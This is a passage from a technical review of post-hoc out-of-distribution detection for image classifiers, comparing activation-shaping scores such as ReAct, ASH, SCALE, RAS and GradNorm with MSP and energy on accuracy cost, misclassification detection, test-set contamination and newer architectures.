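Input D of the small network, (3, 0, 0, 0), shows why ActSub needs both the decisive and the insignificant part of an activation. The direction (1, 1, 1, 0) determines the logit for class 1, so D's decisive part is its projection onto that direction, (1, 1, 1, 0), which is identical to A. D's insignificant part is (2, −1, −1, 0), while A's is zero. ReAct could separate D from A by clipping D's peak, but the projection removes that peak from the decisive part, so only the insignificant part distinguishes the two inputs.

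The ImageNet results show a similar division of labour. The figures are FPR95, in per cent, for the ResNet-50.

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE on all features | 9.50 | 23.27 | 34.51 | 12.93 | 20.05 |
| Decisive part only, with SCALE | 6.71 | 15.16 | 21.95 | 43.48 | 21.82 |
| Insignificant part only | 42.80 | 56.71 | 69.23 | 8.53 | 44.32 |
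| ActSub | 7.19 | 16.73 | 25.64 | 11.01 | 15.14 |

Unlike SCALE, ActSub clearly improves on ReAct for the outdoor scenes. Its decisive part alone does poorly on Textures, but adding the similarity score corrects this. Splitting the features matters, because adding a similarity score computed from all of them to ordinary SCALE gave 20.57%, no better than SCALE by itself.

On OpenOOD, adding ActSub to SCALE lowered FPR95 from 59.76% to 52.60% on near-OOD data and from 16.53% to 14.29% on far-OOD data. Replacing SCALE with ASH-S gave 52.46% and 14.22%, so also pruning the low activations makes practically no difference after the projection. ActSub with ReAct did almost as well on far-OOD data, at 15.57%, but its FPR95 was much higher on near-OOD data, at 65.36%. Unlike SCALE, ActSub needs training images.

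### Penalising evidence against the predicted class

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues used the weights in a simpler way. They first proved that as SCALE's factor grows, the energy score approaches the largest logit. On the ResNet-50, the largest logit accounted for 97.6% of the energy score for ID pictures and 92.3% for OOD pictures before scaling, and at least 99.9% for both after scaling. This shift explains little of SCALE's success, because the largest logit alone had an AUROC of 84.00%, compared with 83.71% for energy and 90.24% for SCALE. But it means a correction to SCALE can focus on the evidence for the predicted class.

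Each feature adds W_ci h_i to the logit of the predicted class c. Let P be the sum of the positive contributions and N the total size of the negative ones, so that the logit is P − N without the bias. Kim and colleagues define anti-coherence as the negative share:

A = N / (P + N)

On all the ImageNet networks they examined, it tended to be higher for OOD pictures. They subtract a multiple of it from SCALE's exponent:

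r_anti = r_abs − λA

The ratio r_abs is SCALE's r computed from absolute values. It replaces r in networks with negative activations, where r doesn't work properly. After a ReLU, the two ratios are equal.

Suppose two pictures both have r = 1.5 and a top logit of 3. In one, a single feature contributes all 3, so A = 0. In the other, the contributions are 3, 1 and −1, so A = 1/5. With λ = 2, the factor stays at 4.48 for the first picture and falls to 3.00 for the second, so their top logits become 13.4 and 9.0. The penalty would not have helped with B or D, because their evidence, though concentrated, is entirely positive.

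On networks that end in a ReLU, the penalty is the only change to SCALE's formula, and it helps little on ImageNet. The average FPR95 fell from 38.97% to 38.65% on the ResNet-50 and from 47.43% to 46.10% on a MobileNetV2. The gain was much larger on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, where SCALE had lowered the energy score's AUROC from 89.64% to 86.21% and adding the penalty raised it to 91.62%. But the FPR95 with the penalty was 40.68%, no better than the unedited score's 40.38%. Compared with the unedited score, the method therefore ranked pictures better overall but did not accept fewer OOD pictures at the usual threshold. On CIFAR-100, it did worse than several of its rivals, and Kim and colleagues suspect the cause is the small number of training images per class.

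## How much classification accuracy does detection cost?

Adding a detector to a classifier can reduce accuracy on in-distribution inputs in three ways. Activation shaping changes the features that the final layer uses, which can change the predicted class. The detector also rejects some inputs that the network would have classified correctly, and accepts some that it misclassifies. Papers on activation shaping usually report only the first effect, by giving the accuracy of the edited network. That loss is about one or two percentage points, and a simple change to the system removes it. The other two effects can be larger.

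### Labels that change when activations are edited

Sun and colleagues measured both detection and ID accuracy on the ImageNet ResNet-50 at seven clipping percentiles. All figures except the limit c are percentages.

| Clipping percentile p | Limit c | FPR95 | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | none | 58.41 | 75.08 |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.57 | 75.12 |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.39 | 74.76 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.43 | 73.75 |
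| 85 | 0.84 | 34.08 | 72.91 |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.51 | 71.93 |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.62 | 67.14 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.70 | 1.22 |

Clipping only the highest 1% of activations lowers FPR95 by 14 points without reducing accuracy. Clipping at p = 95 gives 85% of the improvement seen at p = 90, with about a quarter of the accuracy loss. Lowering p from 95 to 90 reduces FPR95 by four more points and accuracy by one point. Below 90, detection and accuracy both get worse.

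At p = 10, about 90% of the activations exceed the limit and become equal, which removes most of the information about which features were strong. When Djurisic and colleagues randomised the activations left after 90% pruning, accuracy was still 73.51%. The label seems to depend much more on which features respond most strongly than on how strongly they respond. That would explain why mild clipping lowers accuracy so little, since the clipped features still have the largest activations.

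How much accuracy ReAct loses at p = 90 depends on the baseline. The loss is 1.3 points in Sun and colleagues' own figures and 2.4 points in those of Djurisic and colleagues, who report a fall from 76.13% to 73.75%. The smaller loss is better founded. Both papers give the same clipped accuracy to the second decimal, so Djurisic and colleagues probably took it from the ReAct paper and compared it with a baseline from their own test setup. The baselines may differ because Sun and colleagues resize every image to 224 × 224 pixels, while the standard procedure for this network resizes and then crops.

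It is therefore safer to compare the accuracy after each edit with the unedited accuracy from the same setup. The table lists both for the ImageNet ResNet-50, in per cent, including figures from Xu, Chen and colleagues and from Guglielmo and Masana.

| Edit | Reported by | Unedited accuracy | Edited accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, p = 90 | Sun and colleagues | 75.08 | 73.75 | 1.33 |
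| ReAct | Xu, Chen and colleagues | 76.18 | 75.58 | 0.60 |
| ASH-S, 65% pruned | Djurisic and colleagues | 76.13 | 76.01 | 0.12 |
| ASH-S, 85% pruned | Xu, Chen and colleagues | 76.18 | 75.51 | 0.67 |
| ASH-S, 90% pruned | Djurisic and colleagues | 76.13 | 74.98 | 1.15 |
| ASH-B, 65% pruned | Djurisic and colleagues | 76.13 | 74.12 | 2.01 |
| RAS | Guglielmo and Masana | 76.17 | 76.04 | 0.13 |
| SCALE | Xu, Chen and colleagues | 76.18 | 76.18 | 0.00 |

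Measured this way, ASH-B loses more accuracy than ReAct, although its final accuracy is higher (74.12% versus 73.75%). In Xu, Chen and colleagues' test, which uses one setup for all methods, ReAct and ASH-S lose almost the same amount. ReAct's loss there is less than half what Sun and colleagues found. Xu, Chen and colleagues used the OpenOOD benchmark, which tunes each method on separate OOD data, and this tuning may have led to a higher clipping limit for ReAct.

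With ASH-S, accuracy falls as more activations are pruned, reaching 65.0% at 99% pruning. ASH-B also loses accuracy when too little is pruned, because it gives all the remaining activations the same value. Light pruning flattens most of the feature vector, and with no pruning every image becomes a constant vector and the classifier no longer works. ASH-B's accuracy is highest with 80% to 90% of activations pruned, but Djurisic and colleagues got its best ImageNet detection with 65% pruned.

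RAS, which keeps the ranking of a picture's features but gives every picture the same set of values, hardly affects the predicted labels. Guglielmo and Masana tested eight combinations of dataset and network. The largest loss in accuracy was 0.21 points, for a ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes, and it rose very slightly in two cases. This fits the experiment with random values.

### Does scaling leave the label unchanged?

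SCALE multiplies all of an image's activations by the same factor, and Xu, Chen and colleagues state that this guarantees unchanged ID accuracy. The guarantee is exact only if the final layer has no bias, because the factor multiplies Wh but not b in the logits Wh + b.

Suppose that Wh = (2.0, 2.1) and b = (0.2, 0). The logits are (2.2, 2.1), so the network predicts class 1. SCALE multiplies the features by exp(r), and r is at least 1 after a ReLU, so the smallest possible factor is about 2.72. Multiplying the features by this factor changes the logits to (5.64, 5.71) and the prediction to class 2.

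The logits sWh + b have the same largest entry as Wh + b/s, so scaling by s gives the same label as dividing the network's bias by s. A label can change only where the bias decided it, which should be rare if the biases are small. We can't tell how rare from the published accuracies, because Xu, Chen and colleagues list 76.18% for the scaled network in one table and 76.13% in another, a difference of 25 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

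Scaling the last layer's activations changes the softmax probabilities, although Djurisic and colleagues claim that it does not affect the softmax output. Without a bias, scaling preserves the order of the classes, but if the logits are (3, 0, 0), a factor of 4.48 raises the top probability from 0.91 to above 0.9999. A system that shows its users a confidence level should therefore compute it from the unscaled logits.

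### Taking the label from the original activations

Sun and colleagues mention a remedy in passing. Once the detector has accepted an input, the system can go back to the original activations for the label and use the edited ones only for the score:

label = the class with the largest entry of Wh + b

score = log Σ_k exp(f̄_k), with f̄ = Wh̄ + b

Every accepted input then gets the label that the unedited network would have given it. This takes one more pass through the final layer, which on a ResNet-50 is about 2 million multiplications, compared with roughly 4 billion for the whole network. The same fix works for ASH, SCALE and RAS when they edit the penultimate activations. GradNorm doesn't need it, because it computes its score without changing the features or the logits.

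When ReAct uses clipped activations only for detection and unclipped activations for classification, p = 90 gives an FPR95 of 31.43% and an accuracy of 75.08%, a better combination than any row of the percentile table. Because clipping no longer affects accuracy, p can be chosen for detection alone.

Djurisic and colleagues plot AUROC against ID accuracy and conclude that ASH offers the best compromise, and Xu, Chen and colleagues later use the same kind of plot to argue for SCALE. These plots are much less informative if the system also classifies from the unedited activations. For methods that edit the penultimate activations, this takes a single matrix multiplication, although Djurisic and colleagues argue that detection should not require a "cumbersome parallel setup" beside the classifier. Every method then has the accuracy of the unedited network, and the methods differ only in how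 well they detect OOD inputs. On the ResNet-50, SCALE keeps its lead in detection but loses its advantage in accuracy.

The curves still apply to a system that can run only one path, for instance because its software returns one set of logits. They would also matter for edits in earlier layers, where separate paths require running the rest of the network twice, though few people would want to edit there. When Djurisic and colleagues pruned 90% of the activations in the first block of the ResNet-50, accuracy fell to 28.57% and FPR95 was 93.55%, hardly better than guessing.

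Even if the curves show how much an edit damages the features, they are a poor guide to detection. Randomising the activations left after 65% pruning lowered accuracy by four points, to 72.16%, but still improved detection.

### Familiar inputs that the detector rejects

The usual threshold rejects 5% of ID inputs whichever score a detector uses, so FPR95 doesn't measure the loss in classification accuracy. That loss can differ between scores because they can reject different inputs. If the network would classify 7,500 of 10,000 ID inputs correctly and the detector rejects 500, the loss depends on how many of those 500 are among the 7,500.

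| Which 500 it rejects | Correct answers left | Mistakes left | Accuracy on accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only mistakes | 7,500 | 2,000 | 78.9% |
| A random sample | 7,125 | 2,375 | 75.0% |
| Only correct answers | 7,000 | 2,500 | 73.7% |

All three detectors could have the same FPR95. The one that rejects at random loses 375 correct answers, almost three times the net 133 that clipping at p = 90 would lose if the label came from the clipped features. The effect of a rejection depends on what happens to the input next. A person may still label it correctly, but that person's time costs money.

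The 5% figure also holds only if the inputs resemble those used to set the threshold. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) zoomed in on an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich. The network still gave it the same label, but the photograph's ReAct score fell by about 40 percentiles among the scores of images from unfamiliar classes. A camera with a different lens could therefore push the scores of many familiar objects below the threshold.

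*OpenOOD v1.5* includes a "full-spectrum" test that counts it as an error to reject a picture of a known class taken under changed conditions, because a blurry dog is still a dog. Detectors can easily make this error because the changes show up in low-level image statistics. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a simple model of those statistics identified such pictures almost perfectly without having to recognise what was in them.

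Rejecting a blurry photo of a dog loses a correct classification only if the network would have labeled it a dog. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) counts a detector as wrong when it rejects an input that the network classifies correctly or accepts one that the network misclassifies. Under that definition, a good detector should also reject inputs from known classes that the network misclassifies.

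### Do these scores catch mistakes on known classes?

Hendrycks and Gimpel originally proposed MSP for detecting both misclassified and OOD inputs, because both tend to have lower top probabilities than correctly classified inputs. Researchers who work on failure detection or selective classification, where a classifier may decline to answer, still want to reject both. The standard OOD test, however, treats misclassified ID inputs as ones the detector should accept.

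The small network shows how a score can be good at one job and bad at the other. Suppose a familiar input F has the features (1, 1, 1, 3), with equally strong evidence for class 1 and class 2. Its logits are (3, 3, 0), so the choice between those two classes is close to a coin toss. The table compares F with A, the clear example of class 1.

| Input | MSP | Energy | GradNorm | Energy with ReAct, c = 1 |
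|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0.91 | 3.09 | 3.46 | 3.09 |
| F: (1, 1, 1, 3) | 0.49 | 3.72 | 3.71 | 3.17 |

Only MSP gives F the lower score. The energy score adds up the evidence for all the classes, so a second strong candidate raises it. GradNorm rises because F has twice the feature norm, and clipping doesn't restore the right order. Scoring F higher is reasonable for a detector of new classes, since F does belong to a known class, but it is a fault in a system that needs correct answers.

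The same thing happens on real networks. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes, with an average error rate of 19.01%. They set each score's threshold to accept 95% of the *correctly classified* ID inputs, so every score rejects the same number of correct answers. They then measured how many misclassified ID inputs and how many OOD inputs were accepted, averaging the OOD results over nine datasets. The last column applies their rates to 10,000 ID inputs and 1,000 OOD inputs.

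| Score | AUROC, correct against misclassified | Misclassified inputs accepted | OOD inputs accepted | Wrong answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.41% | 52.13% | 43.25% | 1,423 |
| Energy | 82.05% | 69.79% | 35.32% | 1,680 |
| GradNorm | 60.17% | 87.88% | 44.41% | 2,115 |
| Feature norm U | 48.06% | 94.70% | 58.70% | 2,387 |

Energy accepts 79 fewer OOD inputs than MSP but 336 more misclassified ID inputs, so the system gives more wrong answers overall. At these rates, energy would give fewer wrong answers than MSP only if there were more than about 4,200 OOD inputs for every 10,000 ID inputs. If accepting an OOD input did ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, about 420 would be enough for energy to do less harm. Which score is better depends on how common and how harmful OOD inputs are, and users often don't know how common they are.

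GradNorm detects few of the network's misclassifications, and on a DenseNet-121 its AUROC for this task was 50.18%, which is about chance. Both factors of the score contribute to this weakness. The feature norm carried no useful information about mistakes on the ResNet-50, and on the DenseNet-121 its AUROC was 36.87%, so misclassified inputs tended to have larger norms than correctly classified ones. The output factor V barely falls when a prediction is split between a few classes, so the score barely falls either.

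### When ignoring mistakes looks like better detection

Xia and Bouganis point out that a score can improve its result on an OOD test either by giving OOD inputs values further below those of correctly classified ID inputs, or by giving misclassified ID inputs values closer to those of correctly classified ones. The second change makes the score worse at detecting misclassifications.

In their iNaturalist results, energy distinguished the iNaturalist pictures from all ID inputs better than MSP did. Against correctly classified inputs alone, however, the AUROC was 94.13% for energy and 94.23% for MSP. The AUROC against all ID inputs is a weighted average of the AUROCs against correctly classified and misclassified ones, so energy's whole advantage must have come from the 19% that were misclassified.

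Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested nine detectors, including ReAct and ASH-B, on 13 network architectures. They conclude that modern detectors bring no practical benefit over MSP for catching failures, which agrees with the other studies. They also conclude that these detectors improved on earlier benchmarks only by ignoring misclassified ID inputs. That is probably too sweeping, because energy accepted eight percentage points fewer OOD inputs than MSP, averaged over Xia and Bouganis's nine OOD sets, even when the threshold was set using only correctly classified inputs.

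*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) also gives reason to doubt it. The paper compared 22 scores, including energy and GradNorm, and excluded misclassified ID inputs from the OOD tests. Energy was still regularly among the best scores for near-OOD inputs on a VGG-13 network. MSP and other scores based on the predicted probabilities did best at catching mistakes on known classes, on both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

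Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, propose the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) as a measure for systems whose purpose is to give correct answers. Inputs are accepted one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and the AURC is the average of the error rates among the accepted inputs after each step. Lower is better. Suppose a network misclassifies one of four inputs. If the score ranks that input last, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 25%, and the AURC is 6.25%. If the score ranks it third, the error rates are 0, 0, 33% and 25%, and the AURC is 14.6%.

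MSP was the best score overall in their experiments, which covered new classes, image corruption and unfamiliar subtypes of known classes. However, they don't recommend AURC on the full data for every purpose. To study new classes in particular, they leave out misclassified ID inputs, so that ignoring those inputs neither helps nor hurts a score.

### Using one score for mistakes and another for new classes

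Simple decision theory explains why a single score struggles. Let o be the probability that an input is OOD, and e the probability that the network misclassifies it if it is ID. If accepting an OOD input costs c_ood and accepting an ID mistake costs c_err, the expected cost of accepting the input is

o · c_ood + (1 − o) · e · c_err

The best decision depends on both o and e, so a score that tracks only one of them will accept some inputs that it should reject. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that, under several formulations of the problem, the best strategy must balance detecting misclassified inputs against separating ID from OOD inputs. It proposes using two scores, which improved the results of two existing OOD methods.

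Xia and Bouganis's own method, SIRC, is a way to combine two scores without giving up what MSP does well. In one version, the second score is the feature norm:

SIRC = −(1 − MSP) · (1 + exp(−(U − a)/σ))

Here σ is the standard deviation of U on ID inputs, and a is three standard deviations below the mean. For an input with an average feature norm, the second factor is 1.05, so SIRC ranks these inputs almost exactly as MSP does. The factor rises to 2 at three standard deviations below the mean and 21 at six, so a small feature norm makes even a fairly confident prediction look doubtful. GradNorm also combines the prediction with U, but it multiplies by U at every value of U, so a large norm can offset a low-confidence prediction.

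On the ResNet-50, this version accepted 40.27% of OOD inputs, three points fewer than MSP, and 52.70% of misclassified ID inputs, half a point more. In the example with 11,000 inputs, this reduces the number of wrong answers only slightly, from 1,423 to 1,405. A different pair did better, combining the entropy of the prediction, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, with the length of the part of h outside the main directions of the ID features. It accepted 30.05% of OOD inputs and 54.01% of misclassified ID inputs, for a total of 1,327 wrong answers.

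A system that runs ReAct with separate paths already computes the original logits, which give the label and an MSP for catching mistakes, and the clipped logits, which give an energy score for catching new classes. The simplest rule would accept an input only if both scores pass their thresholds. If each threshold alone accepts 95% of ID inputs, the two together accept between 90% and 95%, so both would have to be looser to keep ID rejections at 5%.

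## On which networks and datasets do these methods fail?

GradNorm does little better than chance on a standard CIFAR-10 network, and pruning activations does far worse than chance on several recent ImageNet networks. ReAct fails less often, but on one ResNet-50 it raised the energy score's FPR95 from 78% to 97%. Some published successes are also less certain than they look because several OOD test sets contain many objects from the known classes.

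### Near-OOD and far-OOD results

*OpenOOD v1.5* benchmarks about forty detection methods on the same data splits, and it runs the post-hoc methods on the same trained networks. Each ID dataset has a near-OOD and a far-OOD group. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which, like CIFAR-10, show everyday objects. The far-OOD sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

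ImageNet has so many classes that similarity in meaning is hard to define, so the researchers grouped its OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them. The near-OOD group contains the sets on which detectors did worse, so lower scores on it are partly a result of how it was defined. These sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other categories of the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-checked images. The far-OOD group keeps the iNaturalist plants and Textures from the 2021 test and adds OpenImage-O, a varied set of photographs.

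The table gives AUROC in per cent. The ASH figures closely match those that Guglielmo and Masana report for ASH-B.

| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: near | Far | ImageNet-200, ResNet-18: near | Far | ImageNet, ResNet-50: near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | 83.34 | 90.13 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 82.50 | 90.86 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| GradNorm | 54.90 | 57.55 | 72.75 | 84.26 | 72.96 | 90.25 |
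| ReAct | 87.11 | 90.42 | 81.87 | 92.31 | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 82.38 | 93.90 | 78.17 | 95.74 |

ReAct and ASH clearly help with far-OOD data on both ImageNet networks. On near-OOD data, they gain only about two points on the full ImageNet and do worse than MSP on the 200-class version. On CIFAR-100, energy, ReAct and ASH score within a point of each other on far-OOD data, at about 80%, while GradNorm scores 69%.

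On CIFAR-10, ReAct did slightly worse on average than plain energy. The difference is well within the variation between the three training runs, although ReAct did worse on five of the six OOD sets. ASH did more than twelve points worse than plain energy, which is much too large a difference to be noise.

GradNorm's average FPR95 on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 is 92.84%, and a random score would get 95%. Huang and colleagues reported 28.39% in 2021, but they used different OOD sets and a much smaller ResNet-20, and they also found that GradNorm gets worse on wider networks. The feature norm U is probably the problem, because with ten classes the other factor, V, ranks confident predictions much as MSP does, and MSP works well on this network. But Park and colleagues found that the feature norm alone worked well on another ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, so the architecture can't be the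 whole explanation.

On the ImageNet ResNet-50, GradNorm's results vary widely between OOD sets. The figures, in per cent, come from Guglielmo and Masana.

| OOD set | Energy: AUROC | GradNorm: AUROC | Energy: FPR95 | GradNorm: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 72.08 | 71.90 | 76.54 | 78.24 |
| NINCO | 79.70 | 74.02 | 60.58 | 79.54 |
| iNaturalist | 90.63 | 93.89 | 31.30 | 32.03 |
| Textures | 88.70 | 92.05 | 45.77 | 43.27 |
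| OpenImage-O | 89.06 | 84.82 | 38.09 | 68.46 |

GradNorm has a higher AUROC than energy only on the two sets that come from the 2021 test. On OpenImage-O, it accepts 30 percentage points more of the OOD images than energy does. The 2021 sets consist of plants, scenery and surface patterns, while NINCO and OpenImage-O include many other kinds of object, so the original test probably made GradNorm look better than it is.

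GradNorm compares better with the other methods in the full-spectrum test, where blurred pictures, drawings and newly collected photographs of known classes count as ID. Average AUROC on ImageNet falls from 84.0% to 66.7% for energy and from 87.2% to 73.6% for ReAct, but only from 83.3% to 75.2% for GradNorm. The smaller drop may be another effect of GradNorm's insensitivity to uncertain predictions, since the network classifies only 54% of the full-spectrum ID images correctly. GradNorm has no advantage over energy at the 95% threshold, where its FPR95 is 69.6% and energy's is 68.8%.

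### Known objects in the OOD test sets

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined 400 random images from each of the common OOD datasets for ImageNet. Many of the images contained an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Sometimes the OOD category overlaps with an ImageNet class, as hayfields in Places do with hay. In other cases the object is there by chance, such as a zebra among the "striped" images in Textures.

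To see how much this matters, suppose an ideal detector rejects every image without a known object and treats every image with one as an ordinary ID image. If a share q of the test set contains known objects, the detector will accept 95% of that share, and those images will rank above a random ID image half the time. Its measured results will be

FPR95 = 0.95q

AUROC = 1 − q/2

The table compares these values with ReAct's results on a ResNet-50. The Places results come from Sun and colleagues, and the rest from Guglielmo and Masana. All figures are percentages.

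| OOD set | Images with known objects | Ideal detector: FPR95 | ReAct: FPR95 | Ideal detector: AUROC | ReAct: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 | 56.5 | 33.9 | 70.3 | 91.6 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 39.5 | 77.6 | 79.2 | 73.0 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 24.3 | 29.6 | 87.2 | 92.8 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 4.7 | 32.6 | 97.6 | 91.9 |
| iNaturalist | 2.5 | 2.4 | 16.7 | 98.8 | 96.3 |
| NINCO | 0 | 0 | 55.8 | 100 | 81.7 |

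On Places, ReAct appears to beat the ideal detector by a wide margin, but it can only do so by rejecting at least 43% of the images that contain a known object. These objects may be small or in the background, so the images may still look unlike ImageNet photographs. In that case, the result measures how well ReAct detects unusual-looking pictures, which is a different task from recognising new classes.

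ReAct's improvement on the iNaturalist plants is much more reliable evidence. Clipping lowered FPR95 there by 35 points in the 2021 test, and contamination could explain only a tiny part of that. SSB-hard has the opposite problem to Places, because errors in its test set would limit even an ideal detector to an AUROC of 79%. These errors partly explain the low near-OOD results on ImageNet.

Bitterwolf and colleagues then removed the contaminated images and tested two scores on a vision transformer (ViT). On Places, FPR95 fell by 19.6 points for MSP and by 26.3 for the Mahalanobis score, which widened the gap between them. The ranking of methods also changed between the older datasets and NINCO. On one ViT, the best method changed from ViM to Mahalanobis. ViM combines energy with a measure of how far h lies outside the main feature directions. NINCO also has different OOD classes, so cleaning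 may not explain the whole change in ranking. They did not test GradNorm or ASH.

OpenOOD v1.5 includes NINCO but still uses SSB-hard and Textures. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists another hand-checked dataset, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes.

### Why pruning and scaling fail on newer networks

Guglielmo and Masana compared activation-shaping methods across architectures, always using the energy score. EfficientNet and ConvNeXt are newer convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. The table gives the average AUROC (%) over the five ImageNet OOD sets.

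| Edit | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.03 | 76.76 | 69.36 | 59.36 | 72.35 |
| ReAct | 87.15 | 84.27 | 77.87 | 80.85 | 79.12 |
| ASH-P | 85.44 | 63.24 | 31.68 | 16.89 | 22.32 |
| ASH-S | 89.68 | 56.18 | 32.59 | 26.86 | 22.68 |
| SCALE | 90.42 | 59.05 | 60.10 | 65.22 | 68.64 |
| AdaSCALE-A | 91.62 | 84.62 | 84.32 | 85.79 | 82.43 |
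| RAS | 86.55 | 83.78 | 83.31 | 84.86 | 81.48 |

SCALE is the best single-pass method on the ResNet-50 but does worse than the unedited score on three of the other four networks. ASH-P falls to 16.89% on ConvNeXt-B, which means that OOD images usually get a higher score than in-distribution images.

Guglielmo and Masana attribute scaling's failure to negative activations. A ResNet ends in a ReLU, but many newer networks use smoother functions that can output negative numbers. In a list of ten highly accurate ImageNet models, only two guaranteed nonnegative features. Negative values can make the total activation in SCALE's ratio r small or negative, so r may fall below 1 and no longer has a clear meaning.

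To see the problem, suppose we subtract the same number s from every feature and adjust the final layer's bias so that every input still gets exactly the same logits. The ten activations used earlier added up to 6, and the highest three added up to 4.

| Subtracted from each feature | Total | Highest three | r | Scaling factor exp(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 1.50 | 4.48 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 1.49 |
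| 0.7 | −1 | 1.9 | −0.53 | 0.59 |

All three networks make identical predictions, but SCALE enlarges the features in the first two and shrinks them in the third. Clipping avoids this problem. A limit set at a percentile of the ID activations moves down by s along with the features, and

min(h_i − s, c − s) = min(h_i, c) − s

The adjusted bias cancels the final −s, so the clipped logits don't change. The same is true of RAS, because its reference profile also shifts with the features.

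This example also helps to explain ASH-P's results, which the ratio r can't explain because ASH-P doesn't use it. After a ReLU, zero is the lowest possible activation and usually means that a feature is absent. If s = 0.5, the low activations range from −0.4 to 0, and "pruning" them to zero raises five of them. The biggest failures in the table all involve setting features to zero, so this is probably a more serious problem than an unreliable r.

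The total should also be small on ConvNeXt and ViT, because these networks apply layer normalisation just before the final layer. For each picture, layer normalisation subtracts the average feature value and divides by the standard deviation, so the features of every picture add up to zero and have the same L2 norm. It then applies a learned multiplier and offset to each feature. Layer normalisation should also weaken GradNorm on these networks, because GradNorm's factor U depends partly on the overall size of the features.

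Clipping is still a partial solution because it only caps high activations. A feature of −3 with a weight of −1 adds 3 to a logit, just as a feature of 3 with a weight of 1 does, but ReAct does not change the negative feature. On ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16, OOD activations differ from ID activations at both the high and low ends. RAS replaces values at both ends, which may be why its FPR95 on ConvNeXt-B is 45.29%, compared with 64.06% for ReAct.

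Guglielmo and Masana state that RAS beats all the compared methods in every setting except the ImageNet ResNet-50. That is true of FPR95 in their main comparison, but in AUROC other methods also beat it on the 200-class ImageNet network and EfficientNet-B0. AdaSCALE, which they report separately, has a version with a higher AUROC than RAS in seven of the eight settings. AdaSCALE also multiplies the features, so scaling can still work with negative activations.

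### When beating energy is not enough

ReAct's gain of more than 21 points on ConvNeXt-B is relative to a very poor energy score. On NINCO, with a ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet-1k, Bitterwolf and colleagues found an AUROC of 64.6% for energy, 72.9% for ReAct and 81.1% for MSP, so clipping closed only about half of the gap between energy and MSP.

ReAct with the energy score was tested on 26 networks. For each plain score, the table shows on how many of these networks ReAct had a lower FPR95 than that score. The FPR95 values are averages over NINCO's 64 classes.

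| Training | Networks | ReAct better than energy | ReAct better than MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k only | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Other pretraining | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 26 | 19 | 14 |

Clipping activations usually improves the energy score, but the clipped score beats MSP on only slightly more than half of the networks. Pretraining has a large effect. ImageNet-21k includes some of NINCO's classes, which could give networks pretrained on it an unfair advantage, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the benefit of pretraining was not substantially different on those classes.

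ReAct became known for its results on ResNet-50, but its worst result was also on a ResNet-50. Its FPR95 there was 97.4%, compared with 77.9% for energy and 72.4% for MSP. In Guglielmo and Masana's test, also on a ResNet-50, ReAct's FPR95 on NINCO was 55.8%. The two papers average slightly differently, one over classes and the other over images, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than 40 points. The network on which ReAct failed has an ID accuracy of 80.4% and the other about 76%, so they were trained with different recipes. The choice of clipping limit may also have contributed.

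### How training changes the ranking

The experiments in *OpenOOD v1.5* show a similar effect for GradNorm on ResNet-50 networks trained with different data augmentations, which vary the training pictures. In the full-spectrum far-OOD test, GradNorm's AUROC was 83.5% after standard training and 70.0% after PixMix, which mixes training pictures with complex patterns such as fractals. MSP's AUROC rose from 72.3% to 73.5%. GradNorm therefore went from 11 points ahead of MSP to more than three points behind, while the network's accuracy improved.

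Augmentation can also help. Training with another method, AugMix, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 78.2% to 82.2%, but MSP's only from 76.0% to 77.5%. A detector's result on one trained ResNet-50 is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for a property of the network that predicts which scores will work. They compared scores on VGG-13 networks trained from scratch and on fine-tuned ViTs, using four ID datasets. For each combination of network type, training method, ID dataset and degree of shift, they identified the group of scores that a statistical test could not distinguish from the best one.

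On the VGG-13 networks, energy did well on near-OOD data, but scores that don't depend on the overall size of h did better as the OOD classes became more distant. This fits energy's known sensitivity to large features. GradNorm was not among the scores that won most often on these networks. On the ViTs, the best scores were mostly those that measure how badly the main directions of the ID features reconstruct h, and GradNorm reached the top group for far-OOD data on TinyImageNet.

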